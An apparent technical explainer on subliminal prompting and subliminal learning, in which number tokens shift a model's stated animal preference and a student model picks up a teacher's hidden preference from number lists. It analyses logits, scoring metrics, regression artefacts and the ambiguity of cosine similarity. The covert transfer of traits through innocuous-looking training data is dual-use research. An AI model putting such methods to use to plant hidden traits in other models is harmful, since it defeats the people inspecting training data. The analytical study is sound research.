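# Fixed token vectors and contextual hidden states: when a dissociation between them shows distinct mechanisms in language models

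## How a language model turns context into next-token scores

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every item that could come next. To write an answer, software picks one item, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues instructed a chat model, Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct, to love the number 087, and then asked for its favourite animal. "Owl" had a probability of about 1% without the instruction and was among the five most likely answers with it. When the number was 23, the model's preference for "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. The prompts mentioned neither animal, and the researchers did not retrain the model between measurements.

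The association between "087" and "owl" could arise in either of two ways. Training gives a model a vector (a list of numbers) for each token it can produce, and these vectors then stay fixed. The vectors for "087" and "owl" may overlap, in which case the association existed before any prompt. This is roughly the token entanglement hypothesis, which holds that raising one token's probability raises an unrelated token's because their vectors overlap. Alternatively, the model may compute something from the instruction that happens to favour owls. The short calculation that leads from a prompt to a score for "owl" settles part of the question.

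### Tokens and their two vectors

The items are tokens, which include common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and runs of digits. A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Velmurugan (2026) counts 1,110 Llama tokens that consist of one to three digits in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, a study of the owl effect in Llama and Qwen models. These are all the possible strings of one to three digits (10 + 100 + 1,000), so "087" is one token in Llama, distinct from "87". The Qwen3 models in the same study split a three-digit number into three tokens, so "087" has no single vector in those models.

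Each token has an input vector, which represents it when it occurs in the prompt, and an output vector, which the model uses to score it as a possible next token. The output vector of token t, written u_t, is a row of the output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix. Both vectors have d entries, where d is the model's hidden size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives d as 4,096 for the 8B version of Llama 3 and 8,192 for the 70B version. The 8B model's output matrix holds about 525 million numbers.

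Some models save space by using one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens. GPT-2 and Gemma do this, as Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) note in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, while Llama 3 and OLMo 2 use two matrices. The Qwen3 family includes both designs, with one matrix in the 4B model and two in the 8B model (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025).

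Where the matrices are separate, a token's two vectors point in largely unrelated directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.012 between input and output vectors in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports largely perpendicular pairs in several other models with separate matrices. The two sets are still partly related, since the cosine rose to 0.574 when Lopardo and colleagues fitted the best linear map from one to the other, but the model has to convert between them.

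### Layers, attention and the owl prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means that they pass the text through a stack of similar layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 80 in the 70B model). At each token position the model holds a hidden state h, again a vector of d numbers. It starts as the token's input vector, and every layer adds two updates to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, layer ℓ computes

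h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it.

The feed-forward update uses the hidden state at only one position. The model multiplies that hidden state by a learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers.

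Attention connects positions through heads that work in parallel within each layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the calculation for one head. The head compares the hidden state at the current position with itself and with those at all earlier positions, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each of these hidden states by a learned matrix, sums the products in proportion to the weights, and adds the total to the current position's stream. A head with a large weight on an earlier token therefore copies a transformed version of that token's hidden state to the current position.

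In Velmurugan's version of the experiment, the system message (the instructions placed ahead of a conversation) tells the model in four short sentences that it loves a certain number, that it thinks about this number all the time, that the number is its favourite, and that its answers should be full of this love. The user then asks for the model's favourite animal. The reply is already written up to the words "My favorite animal is the", so an animal should come next. A second condition names an animal in the system message instead, and keeps the same question and unfinished reply. In that condition, Velmurugan scores the number tokens, even though an animal belongs in that position and any number is a very unlikely continuation.

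The last token before the answer is "the", whichever number the system message names. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case of a transformer with no layers, which multiplies the last token's input vector by the output matrix. Such a model would give "owl" the same score after 087 as after 088, because it would use only the vector for "the". In a real model, some attention head has to carry information forward from the number's position, perhaps through the words in between. Without that, there is no owl effect, however much any two output vectors overlap.

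### From hidden state to probability

After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state h at the final position. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides h by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. (An older method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean.) Doubling every entry of h leaves the normalised vector N(h) unchanged, so the next-token scores depend on the direction of h but not its length.

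The raw score of token t, its logit, is the dot product of its output vector with the normalised state:

z_t = u_t · N(h).

One multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The logit is large when the vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point apart. The softmax function then converts all the logits into probabilities:

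p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s),

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary.

A made-up model with two dimensions and three tokens illustrates this. Its learned constants in N are all 1. Suppose a neutral prompt produces the final hidden state (7, 1). The root mean square of 7 and 1 is 5, so N(h) = (1.4, 0.2). Suppose the prompt about 087 produces (3, 3), which normalises to (1, 1).

| Token | Output vector | Logit, neutral prompt | Probability | Logit, 087 prompt | Probability |
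|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl | (1, 2) | 1.8 | 0.234 | 3.0 | 0.705 |
| cat | (2, 0) | 2.8 | 0.637 | 2.0 | 0.259 |
| dog | (1, −1) | 1.2 | 0.129 | 0.0 | 0.035 |

Under the neutral prompt, the logit for "owl" is 1 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.8. The exponentials of the three logits are about 6.05, 16.44 and 3.32, which add up to 25.81, so the probability of "owl" is 6.05 / 25.81, or about 0.234. Under the other prompt, the exponentials are about 20.09, 7.39 and 1, and the probability of "owl" is about 0.705. The most probable token changes from "cat" to "owl", although the second column of the table is the same for both prompts.

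That column represents the fixed part of a real model. After training, u_owl is the same list of 4,096 numbers whether the prompt is about birds, tax law or the number 087, while the hidden state is computed anew each time. Each token's logit is the dot product of its output vector and the hidden state, so every answer depends on both.

What one can do is hold one factor still. Compare "owl" with "cat" under a single prompt, and h is common to both, so the difference in their logits is (u_owl − u_cat) · N(h) and arises because the output vectors differ. Compare a single token under two prompts, and the output vector is common to both:

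change in z_t = u_t · [N(h′) − N(h)],

where h and h′ are the final states under the first and second prompts. In the toy model the bracket is (−0.4, 0.8), which gives the owl +1.2, the cat −0.8 and the dog −1.2.

The owl effect is a comparison of this second sort. The model and the token are the same, and only the hidden state changes in the formula, so in a narrow sense the answer to the opening question is trivial: the hidden state carries the whole effect. The harder question is why 087 moves the hidden state toward u_owl while another number moves it toward u_cat. If the output vectors are enough to predict which number goes with which animal, one could list the pairs without running the model. Otherwise, the explanation has to include how the layers process each number.

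The formula also shows that any explanation from fixed vectors must account for how the number in the prompt affects the owl's logit. The number enters the model through its input vector, and the owl's logit is computed with u_owl. The output vector u_087 is used here only to score "087" as a possible next token, so it does not appear in the owl's logit. In a model with separate input and output matrices, an overlap between u_087 and u_owl can raise the owl's logit only if the layers first turn the number in the prompt into a final state that has a component along u_087. This is quite possible, since a prompt that repeatedly mentions 087 may well make "087" a more likely next token, but it is a claim about what the model computes, which the two output vectors alone cannot establish.

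Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. The token vectors and hidden states both change from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, and they have different numbers of entries in the two models.

### Prompting a frozen model and training a student

Zur and colleagues devised subliminal prompting to explain subliminal learning, a finding that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In this procedure, a prompt about an unrelated token shifts a model's stated preference without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

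In subliminal learning, one model trains on another's output. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The experimenters use a system message to tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls. They then give it a few three-digit numbers and ask it to continue the list with up to ten more numbers and nothing else. They discard every reply that contains anything else. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining lists and never sees the system message. The student often names the owl when it is later asked for its favourite animal. For *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) collected 30,000 such lists for each animal.

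*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that teachers in the original experiments passed on their preferences through computer code and step-by-step reasoning as well as numbers, and that the transfer worked mainly when teacher and student began from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that partly explains this. As Chauhan and Shah (2026) restate it in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average, provided that the two share a starting point. The theorem does not predict the size of the effect in a language model, which depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat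 3% of the time when they trained all its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a rank-1 adapter, a very small add-on.

The adapter for that last student modifies only the attention and feed-forward matrices, so the student has the same output vectors as the model it started from. Its preference for cats comes entirely from a change in how it computes h.

The same formula applies to subliminal prompting and subliminal learning, but different things vary. Subliminal prompting changes the prompt while the weights stay fixed, and the number is in the context when the model answers. In subliminal learning, training changes the weights, and the student answers the same question without necessarily having any number in its context. Training also involves factors that prompting doesn't, such as which tokens the teacher sampled and how the training algorithm turned them into weight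 changes.

Zur and colleagues argue that token entanglement drives the effects of both prompting and training. They point out that both procedures work for bears, cats and penguins, and neither works for bulls, dogs and lions. The overlap is partial, though, since prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals and training for 7. Velmurugan tested the link directly and found that none of three measures taken on frozen models reliably predicted which of 16 animal preferences students would pick up in training. The similarity of the output vectors came closest, with a correlation of 0.56, but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With 16 animals and a single training run for each, the test could easily have missed a real link. Still, a result about prompting needs to be tested separately in training before anyone applies it there, and vice versa.

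## Scoring how strongly a number favours an animal

Testing an explanation of the owl effect requires a score for every pair of number and animal, including the many pairs that show little effect as well as striking ones such as 087 and owl or 23 and cat. Researchers have used several scores, and the choice affects how large the effect looks and, in one case, whether it is positive or negative.

### Forward and reverse scores

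Velmurugan scores each pair in both directions. The forward score is the log probability of the number after the message about loving the animal, and the reverse score is the log probability of the animal after the message about loving the number. For a token t and a prompt x,

s(t | x) = log(p(t | x) + 10⁻¹²).

The small constant keeps the logarithm finite. It also makes the logarithm nearly the same for all tokens with probabilities far below one in a trillion, which may matter for number tokens where an animal is expected.

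The behavioural association for animal a is the correlation between the two scores across all numbers n:

r_a = corr_n { s(n | a), s(a | n) }.

In Llama, the owl has 1,110 forward scores and 1,110 reverse scores. r_owl is close to 1 if the numbers that become likelier in an owl-loving model also make a model name the owl, and close to 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated.

Velmurugan averaged r_a over 18 animals and got 0.109 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.085 for the 70B model. Even the larger correlation accounts for only about 1% of the variance, so the forward scores are a poor guide to which numbers favour the owl. The difference between the models is −0.024, with a 95% interval from −0.056 to +0.009, so the association could have halved or grown slightly. It was higher in the 70B model for 6 of the 18 animals.

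Velmurugan computes r_a separately for each animal, so an animal's overall popularity across numbers does not raise its r_a. The method does not correct for how common each number is. Some numbers are probably more likely than others after any prompt, and if prompts about common numbers also tend to favour animal names in general, every r_a will be somewhat positive even without a special link between 087 and owls. Correlating the owl's forward scores with the cat's reverse scores could test for this.

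The reverse score has a smaller imprecision because it uses only the first token of the animal's name. For "sea turtle", that token is probably "sea", which could also begin "sea otter".

### Ratio, lift and log-odds

Chauhan and Shah measured only how numbers affect the probability of animals' names, using 56 animals from seven groups, including birds, insects and amphibians. They used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct because the base version shows almost no effect. Let P be the probability of an animal's name after a system message about a number, and Q its probability for the same question without that message. The probability ratio is P/Q and the absolute lift is P − Q. For each animal, they report the largest ratio among the numbers they tried.

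That ratio was above 1 for 52 of the 56 animals and above 10 for 35. It was about 500 for eagles, 156 for owls and 1.5 for cats. For dogs it was 0.1, so every number Chauhan and Shah tried made "dogs" at least about ten times less likely. They also tested whether the four animals they took from Zur and colleagues' work had been cherry-picked. The four were no more extreme than four drawn at random from the 56 (p = 0.21), although a test with four animals would detect only gross cherry-picking.

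A ratio above 1 is fairly weak evidence that a number favours one animal in particular, because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose "dogs" fell from 60% to 6% while all other tokens' logits stayed the same. The probability of every other token would then be multiplied by 0.94/0.40, or 2.35. The 60% is invented, but the arithmetic applies whenever a prompt makes a very common answer less likely.

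A third scale is the log-odds of an answer, log(p / (1 − p)). If a prompt adds c to one token's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged, that token's log-odds rise by exactly c. In the made-up cases below, a prompt adds the same 2.2 to the logit of a common, an uncommon or a rare animal.

| Animal | Before | After | Ratio | Lift (percentage points) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
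| Common | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 40 | 2.2 |
| Uncommon | 1% | 8.3% | 8.3 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Rare | 0.01% | 0.09% | 9.0 | 0.08 | 2.2 |

The rare animal shows the largest effect when measured by ratio and hardly any when measured by lift. Lift is the better measure of how often a user would see a different answer. Log-odds are more natural for studying what the prompt did inside the model, because they track the logits.

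Some evidence suggests that small effects also add up on this scale. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, put lists of ten animals in a prompt and asked models whether they preferred the number 5 or 7. They fitted a coefficient for each animal in each position and summed the list's ten coefficients to predict the log-odds of the answer. They repeated this with other irrelevant cues, such as typos and paraphrases, and with other questions. In the median case, the sum explained about 75% of the variance among held-out prompts. By choosing animals whose coefficients pointed the same way, they could make Qwen2.5-14B give either answer with probability 0.993.

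### The baseline on both sides of a regression

In Chauhan and Shah's survey, animals with a large P/Q ratio mostly have a small Q. They regressed the logarithm of P/Q on the logarithm of Q and found an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.699 and a slope of −0.545. At that slope, an animal with a Q ten times smaller has a ratio about 3.5 times larger.

They regard this trend as largely circular. The outcome is log P − log Q and the predictor is log Q, so log Q appears in both. If P were unrelated to Q, the slope would be −1 by arithmetic alone. Medical statisticians know this problem well. In *Recovery after stroke*, Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018) consider patients whose early and later scores after a stroke are unrelated and equally variable. The early score still has a correlation of about −0.71 with improvement, because improvement is the later score minus the early score.

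Chauhan and Shah therefore replaced the ratio with lift. The R² fell to 0.093 and the slope to −0.006, with an interval that includes zero. They concluded that the frequency bias was mostly an artefact of the metric.

The circularity is real, but this conclusion seems too strong. We would expect a slope of −1 if the prompt erased every trace of the baseline, and nobody thinks it does. Chauhan and Shah's own figures imply that it doesn't, because a slope of −0.545 with an R² of 0.699 is possible only if log P and log Q have a correlation of about 0.79.

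A more sensible null hypothesis is that the prompt multiplies every animal's probability by the same factor. Then log P = log Q + c, and the slope is 0. Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, argue for this kind of null in biology. They also allow for measurement error, so if a share R of the variance in the baseline reflects stable differences, the expected slope is R − 1. A language model's probabilities for one exact prompt contain almost no measurement error, so R is close to 1 and the expected slope is close to 0. One could count the arbitrary effects of wording as error, but they would have to make up more than half of the variance in log Q to produce a slope of −0.545. Chauhan and Shah mention this constant-shift reading and accept that, if it is right, the negative slope would show a genuine bias towards rare animals.

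The choice of null value can reverse a finding. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, examined 47 gum lesions in which initial depth correlated at 0.354 with the percentage reduction after surgery. Compared with zero, this correlation suggests that deeper lesions improved more. The right null value for those data was 0.63, and a correlation below that means deeper lesions improved less.

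Lift is not neutral about frequency either. If a prompt triples every animal's probability, the lift is 2Q, which is a thousand times larger for an animal that is a thousand times more common. If lift is about the same for rare and common animals, the probabilities of the rare ones must have increased by a larger proportion. The flat line for lift is therefore consistent with the falling line for the ratio.

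Chauhan and Shah's count of affected animals also depends on the metric, with 52 of 56 affected by ratio and 41 by lift. This difference is odd because, for any one pair of animal and number, P/Q is above 1 exactly when P − Q is above 0. Taking the largest value over the numbers does not explain it, because Q is the same for all of them and so the same number has both the highest ratio and the highest lift. The two counts must differ in some other way that Chauhan and Shah don't state, perhaps in the numbers they cover or in a minimum size for lift. Either count suggests that the effect extends well beyond owls.

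*The Owl Was Never in the Data* (Chauhan, 2025), an earlier account of the survey, was much more dismissive and attributed 78% of the effect to measurement artefact. Chauhan describes this figure as a share of variance, but it can't be, because the regression behind it explained only 73% of the variance with all five predictors. The figure seems to come from the coefficient for frequency, which was −0.783. Chauhan's later paper with Shah drops the 78% and calls only the trend with frequency an artefact, while treating the effect itself as real.

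### Numbers that take several tokens

Qwen and Gemma models split a number into its digits, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), so a number has as many tokens as digits.

The reverse score needs no adjustment for this, because it is still the score of an animal. The forward score needs a rule for combining digits. By the chain rule of probability,

log p(087) = log p(0) + log p(8 | 0) + log p(7 | 0, 8),

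with every term also conditional on the prompt. One can use this sum, or divide it by the number of tokens to get an average. The two are not equally well founded. As *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) points out for answer labels, the sums give the model's own probabilities for the candidate strings, while the average is a common heuristic without that meaning.

Velmurugan applied the exact sum to the 1,000 three-digit strings in two small Qwen models. The mean correlation between forward and reverse scores was −0.050 in Qwen3-0.6B (interval −0.124 to +0.027) and −0.048 in Qwen3-1.7B (−0.088 to −0.008). Scoring only the first digit gave +0.024 and +0.021, but it gives 087 and 012 the same score. Neither rule reproduced the positive association found in Llama.

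Pooling numbers of one, two and three digits and averaging over tokens produces a positive association, because the numbers differ in length. The correlations are +0.097 and +0.233, and the second is about twice the value for Llama 3.1 8B.

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) describes how length affects both rules when a model chooses among labels. The sum penalises long labels, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The average favours labels whose first token is unlikely and whose later tokens are easy to predict, such as "Business & Finance". Numbers after "My favorite animal is the" are plausibly an extreme case, because a digit is very unlikely there but much more likely once another digit has appeared. Suppose the first digit has a log probability of −15 and each later digit −2. For numbers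 of one, two and three digits, the sums are −15, −17 and −19, which favours short numbers, while the averages are −15, −8.5 and about −6.3, which favours long ones.

The law of total covariance shows how this can produce a correlation. Let X be the forward score, Y the reverse score and w the number of digits. Write each X as the mean for its width plus a deviation from that mean, and do the same for Y. When one multiplies these out and averages, the cross terms vanish, because the deviations average to zero within every width. This leaves

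Cov(X, Y) = E_w[Cov(X, Y | w)] + Cov_w(E[X | w], E[Y | w]).

The first term on the right is the average covariance within a width. The other is the covariance between the widths' mean scores.

In each of the two groups {(0, 1), (1, 0)} and {(5, 6), (6, 5)}, Y falls as X rises, with a covariance of −0.25 and a correlation of exactly −1. The group means, (0.5, 0.5) and (5.5, 5.5), are each 2.5 away from the overall mean of (3, 3) in both coordinates, so the covariance between groups is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. The pooled data therefore have a covariance of −0.25 + 6.25 = 6 and a correlation of about +0.92. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives a medical example, in which a higher dose goes with worse recovery among men and among women but with better recovery in the two groups combined.

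For numbers of a single width, the average is the sum divided by a constant, so both rules give the same correlation. They can disagree only when numbers of different widths are pooled. When Velmurugan standardised both scores within each width, the positive values disappeared, leaving correlations of −0.049 and −0.032. The 110 strings with fewer than three digits, out of 1,110, were enough to change the sign.

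Exact sums do not remove the problem. Pooled across widths, they gave −0.098 and −0.162, further below zero than the three-digit strings alone. One would expect this if longer numbers in the prompt tend to go with higher animal scores, since summing ranks long numbers low and averaging ranks them high. Comparing numbers of equal length is safer under either rule.

Numbers may still influence animals in Qwen, since Zur and colleagues found the jump in "cat" in a Qwen model. These results show only a lack of agreement between the two directions, in two Qwen models much smaller than theirs. These two models also differ from Llama in training and architecture, so the comparison cannot show that the tokeniser is the reason.

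### Picking the numbers that rise most

Zur and colleagues found their entangled numbers by telling a model to love an animal and looking for the number tokens whose probability rose most. Some token will always rank first, whether or not it has a special link to the animal. If 1,110 values follow a bell curve, the largest will typically be more than three standard deviations above the mean. Suppose numbers have no effect on average, but individual ratios typically vary by a factor of about three in either direction. The largest of 1,110 ratios would then be around 40.

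*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the general problem of circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers select cases and test them on the same data. The remedy is to select on one part of the data and test on another. Zur and colleagues did something close to this when they chose numbers by the effect of the animal prompt and then tested the effect of the number prompt. Chauhan and Shah's ratios are less protected from circularity because each is the maximum of the quantity they report.

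An effect can be real even if it was selected. A model gives the same probabilities each time it processes the same prompt, so a ratio of 156 for owls would reappear on a repeat. But it may disappear if the prompt is reworded, and we can infer little from it about a typical number.

The data that Zur and colleagues released suggest that much of the apparent link between an animal and a particular number is shared across numbers. For each of ten animals, they give the change in every number token's logit from a neutral prompt to one that declares love for the animal. A histogram of these changes shows a separate bell-shaped cluster for each animal, with the entangled tokens in its right-hand tail. Most of the variation is between animals rather than between numbers. The changes are around +9 for the peacock, but for the octopus even the largest is −0.06, so its most "entangled" number became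 slightly less likely relative to a token whose logit stayed the same.

A rise of 9 in every number's logit does not necessarily make any number more probable. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so if the peacock prompt raised every logit in the vocabulary by 9, the probabilities would not change. Velmurugan's correlation largely avoids this problem because it uses log probabilities and compares numbers within one animal, where a shift common to all of them cancels. Similarity between particular output vectors would have to predict the smaller, number-specific variation that remains.

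## What similarity between output vectors measures

Dividing the dot product of two output vectors by their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u_a, u_b) = u_a · u_b / (|u_a| |u_b|).

The cosine depends only on the vectors' directions, while the dot product also depends on their lengths. Anyone with the weights can compute both without running the model. For the token entanglement hypothesis to hold, one of these measures, or a similar one, must predict which number makes which animal more likely.

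There is a simple case in which they would. Suppose a prompt about 087 moves the normalised final state N(h) some distance along u_087. The logits of both tokens change, in the ratio

(change in z_owl) / (change in z_087) = cos(u_owl, u_087) × |u_owl| / |u_087|.

If the output vectors for "087" and "owl" are equally long and have a cosine of 0.1, moving the hidden state along the "087" vector far enough to add 10 to the logit of "087" adds 1 to the logit of "owl". Raising an animal's probability from 1% to 90% would take an increase of about 6.8 in its logit if all other logits stayed the same. For the same movement to produce that increase, the cosine between the animal's vector and the "087" vector would have to be about 0.68.

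A positive cosine guarantees that two logits rise together if the state moves along one of the two vectors, but not if it moves in another direction. In the three-token model above, the vectors for "owl", (1, 2), and "cat", (2, 0), have a cosine of 0.45. Yet the 087 prompt moved the state by (−0.4, 0.8), which raised the logit for "owl" by 1.2 and lowered the logit for "cat" by 0.8.

### More tokens than dimensions

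Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 output vectors with 4,096 entries each. At most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions, so some pairs of output vectors must have a nonzero dot product. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) describes this constraint, known as the softmax bottleneck, in terms of logits. The model computes 128,256 logits from only 4,096 numbers, so it cannot produce every combination of logits. Among any 4,097 tokens, at least one output vector is a weighted sum of the others, and its logit is always the same weighted sum of theirs.

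Zur and colleagues argue from this bottleneck that unrelated tokens such as "owl" and "087" become entangled. The bottleneck makes some overlap unavoidable, but very little for any one pair. The cosine of two random directions in n dimensions averages zero with a variance of 1/n (*Epistemology of Generative AI*, 2026). In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A vocabulary of 128,256 random vectors contains about 8.2 billion pairs, and the largest cosine among them would be only about 0.1.

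Trained vectors overlap more than this when their tokens have something in common. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that if tokens share attributes and each context involves only a few of them, the best output vectors are weighted sums of a smaller set of shared directions. That would explain why "owl" resembles "hawk", but it gives no reason for "owl" to resemble "087" in particular. Small accidental overlaps could still matter in subliminal learning, because the student trains on tens of thousands of lists and weak signals can add up.

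Zur and colleagues also point out that a model told to love owls still gives other tokens some probability. This would happen even without a bottleneck, because softmax gives every token with a finite logit a positive probability.

### One model, many cosines

Adding the same vector b to every output vector changes the logit of token t from u_t · N(h) to u_t · N(h) + b · N(h). The extra term is the same for all tokens, so it cancels in the softmax, and all probabilities after every prompt stay the same.

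The cosines change, however. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their dot product is 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. Adding (−0.5, −0.5) instead gives two vectors that point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1.

The learned constants in the final normalisation, known as the gain, create a similar ambiguity. Multiplying each column of the output matrix by the matching constant and setting the gain to 1 changes no logit, but it can change the cosine between token vectors. With a gain of (3, 1), the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 8 and their lengths are √10, so the cosine is again 0.8. Two researchers using the same model could therefore report cosines of 0 and 0.8 for the same pair of tokens, depending on whether they folded the gain into the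 matrix.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the general form. For any invertible matrix A and any vector b, one can replace each output vector u by Au + b and each final state by A⁻ᵀN(h), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose, without changing a single probability. An ordinary Llama model would need an extra step before its output to accommodate some choices of A. The two examples above need only different numbers in the same file. (GPT-2 and Gemma use one matrix for both input and output, so there one would have to store a separate output matrix before shifting it.)

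The converse also holds under mild conditions. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem about two models with identical probabilities and the same hidden size. If the hidden states and the differences between output vectors span the whole space, the two models' output vectors must be related by such a map.

The guarantee is much weaker for models whose predictions are only nearly identical. Two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence, the standard measure of distance between predictions, even when no linear map brings their representations close together. This happens because KL divergence gives little weight to changes in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if neither model ever gives a token a probability below τ, the squared distance between their logits is at most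 4 log(τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/128,256, so that factor is at least 70 million. A number is a very unlikely token after "My favorite animal is the", so good next-token prediction alone does little to determine its logit there.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a quantity is a property of the parameters, not of the model, if rewriting the parameters can change it without changing the function the model computes. They accept that the geometry of a trained model's parameters is a fact about those parameters, but say that anyone who wants to generalise from it must show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs. The training method can also affect this geometry. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*,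 studied simple linear models in which cosines were either not unique or depended on the regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small during training.

Training does not set shifts and gains at random, so raw cosine may still predict behaviour, and a reliable correlation with animal preference would be a real finding. A failure to find one is harder to interpret, because the output vectors could hold the relevant information in a form that raw cosine does not capture. Likewise, a weaker correlation in Llama 70B than in 8B could come from a different average vector or gain, with no change in how the model arrives at its favourite animal.

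### Centring, folding and whitening

Centring means subtracting the average output vector from all of them, which cancels any shift b. The usual average counts every token equally, so a word fragment that almost never occurs has as much influence as "the". An average weighted by frequency would also cancel the shift but would give different cosines.

Folding the gain into the output vectors removes the ambiguity about where to store it. The resulting cosine weights all directions of the normalised state equally, although real hidden states probably vary much more in some directions than in others. Models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, need a further correction because the components of their normalised states sum to zero before the gain is applied, so adding any multiple of (1, 1, …, 1) to a single folded output vector doesn't change its logit.

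Park and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy, the causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for multiplying vectors that determines lengths and angles. They want one that makes two concepts perpendicular whenever the concepts can vary independently, as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman can. They represent a concept by the average difference between the output vectors in pairs such as "king" and "queen". They also assume that, for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, its value on one concept gives no information about its value on an independent one. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products, from which they take the simplest while admitting that they have no principle for preferring it:

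⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ C⁻¹ y,

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. This is equivalent to whitening, which stretches the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction. If one replaces each u by Au + b, a difference x becomes Ax and C becomes ACAᵀ. The A's then cancel, and the result is the same for every equivalent version of the model.

The choice of correction matters even in the three-token model, where the gain is already 1.

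| Pair | Raw cosine | Centred | Centred and whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl, cat | 0.45 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| owl, dog | −0.32 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| cat, dog | 0.71 | 0.22 | −0.50 |

Centring changes the sign of the similarity between "owl" and "cat". Whitening makes all three pairs equally similar. It would do this for any three vectors in two dimensions that do not lie on a line, because it turns every triangle into an equilateral one.

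Real vocabularies have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot erase all the differences between pairs. A weaker version of the problem remains, because the average squared dot product between whitened vectors is d, the hidden size, in any model. If the vectors have similar lengths, their typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d, the same as for random directions. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B and found that most unrelated pairs were nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that joy and sadness also look nearly perpendicular after whitening, as do categories made of random words, even with an untrained output matrix. Near-perpendicular vectors are therefore poor evidence that the causal inner product captures meaning.

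Large values are more informative. In Park and colleagues' data, verb forms overlapped with other verb forms, and language pairs with other language pairs. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats structured departures from zero as a sign of association between concepts. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a whitened cosine of 0.2 between "owl" and "087" would be far above the random baseline of about 0.016. But interpreting it would take the method beyond Park and colleagues' argument, which is about differences between words that vary in one concept, and an animal and a number are not such a pair.

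### Length and frequency

Logits depend on the length of the output vector, which cosine ignores. If two output vectors make the same angle with the state, the longer one gets the higher logit when the angle is acute and the lower logit when it is obtuse. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) found that lengths varied widely in small recurrent language models while angles stayed within a narrow range, and that infrequent words often had shorter vectors. This may not hold for newer designs. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reports a roughly bell-shaped distribution of lengths in the Pythia models and suggests that output vectors generally lie near the surface of a sphere. Like cosine, length is not unique, since the shift that turned (1, 0) into (2, 1) also increased the vector's length from 1 to 2.24.

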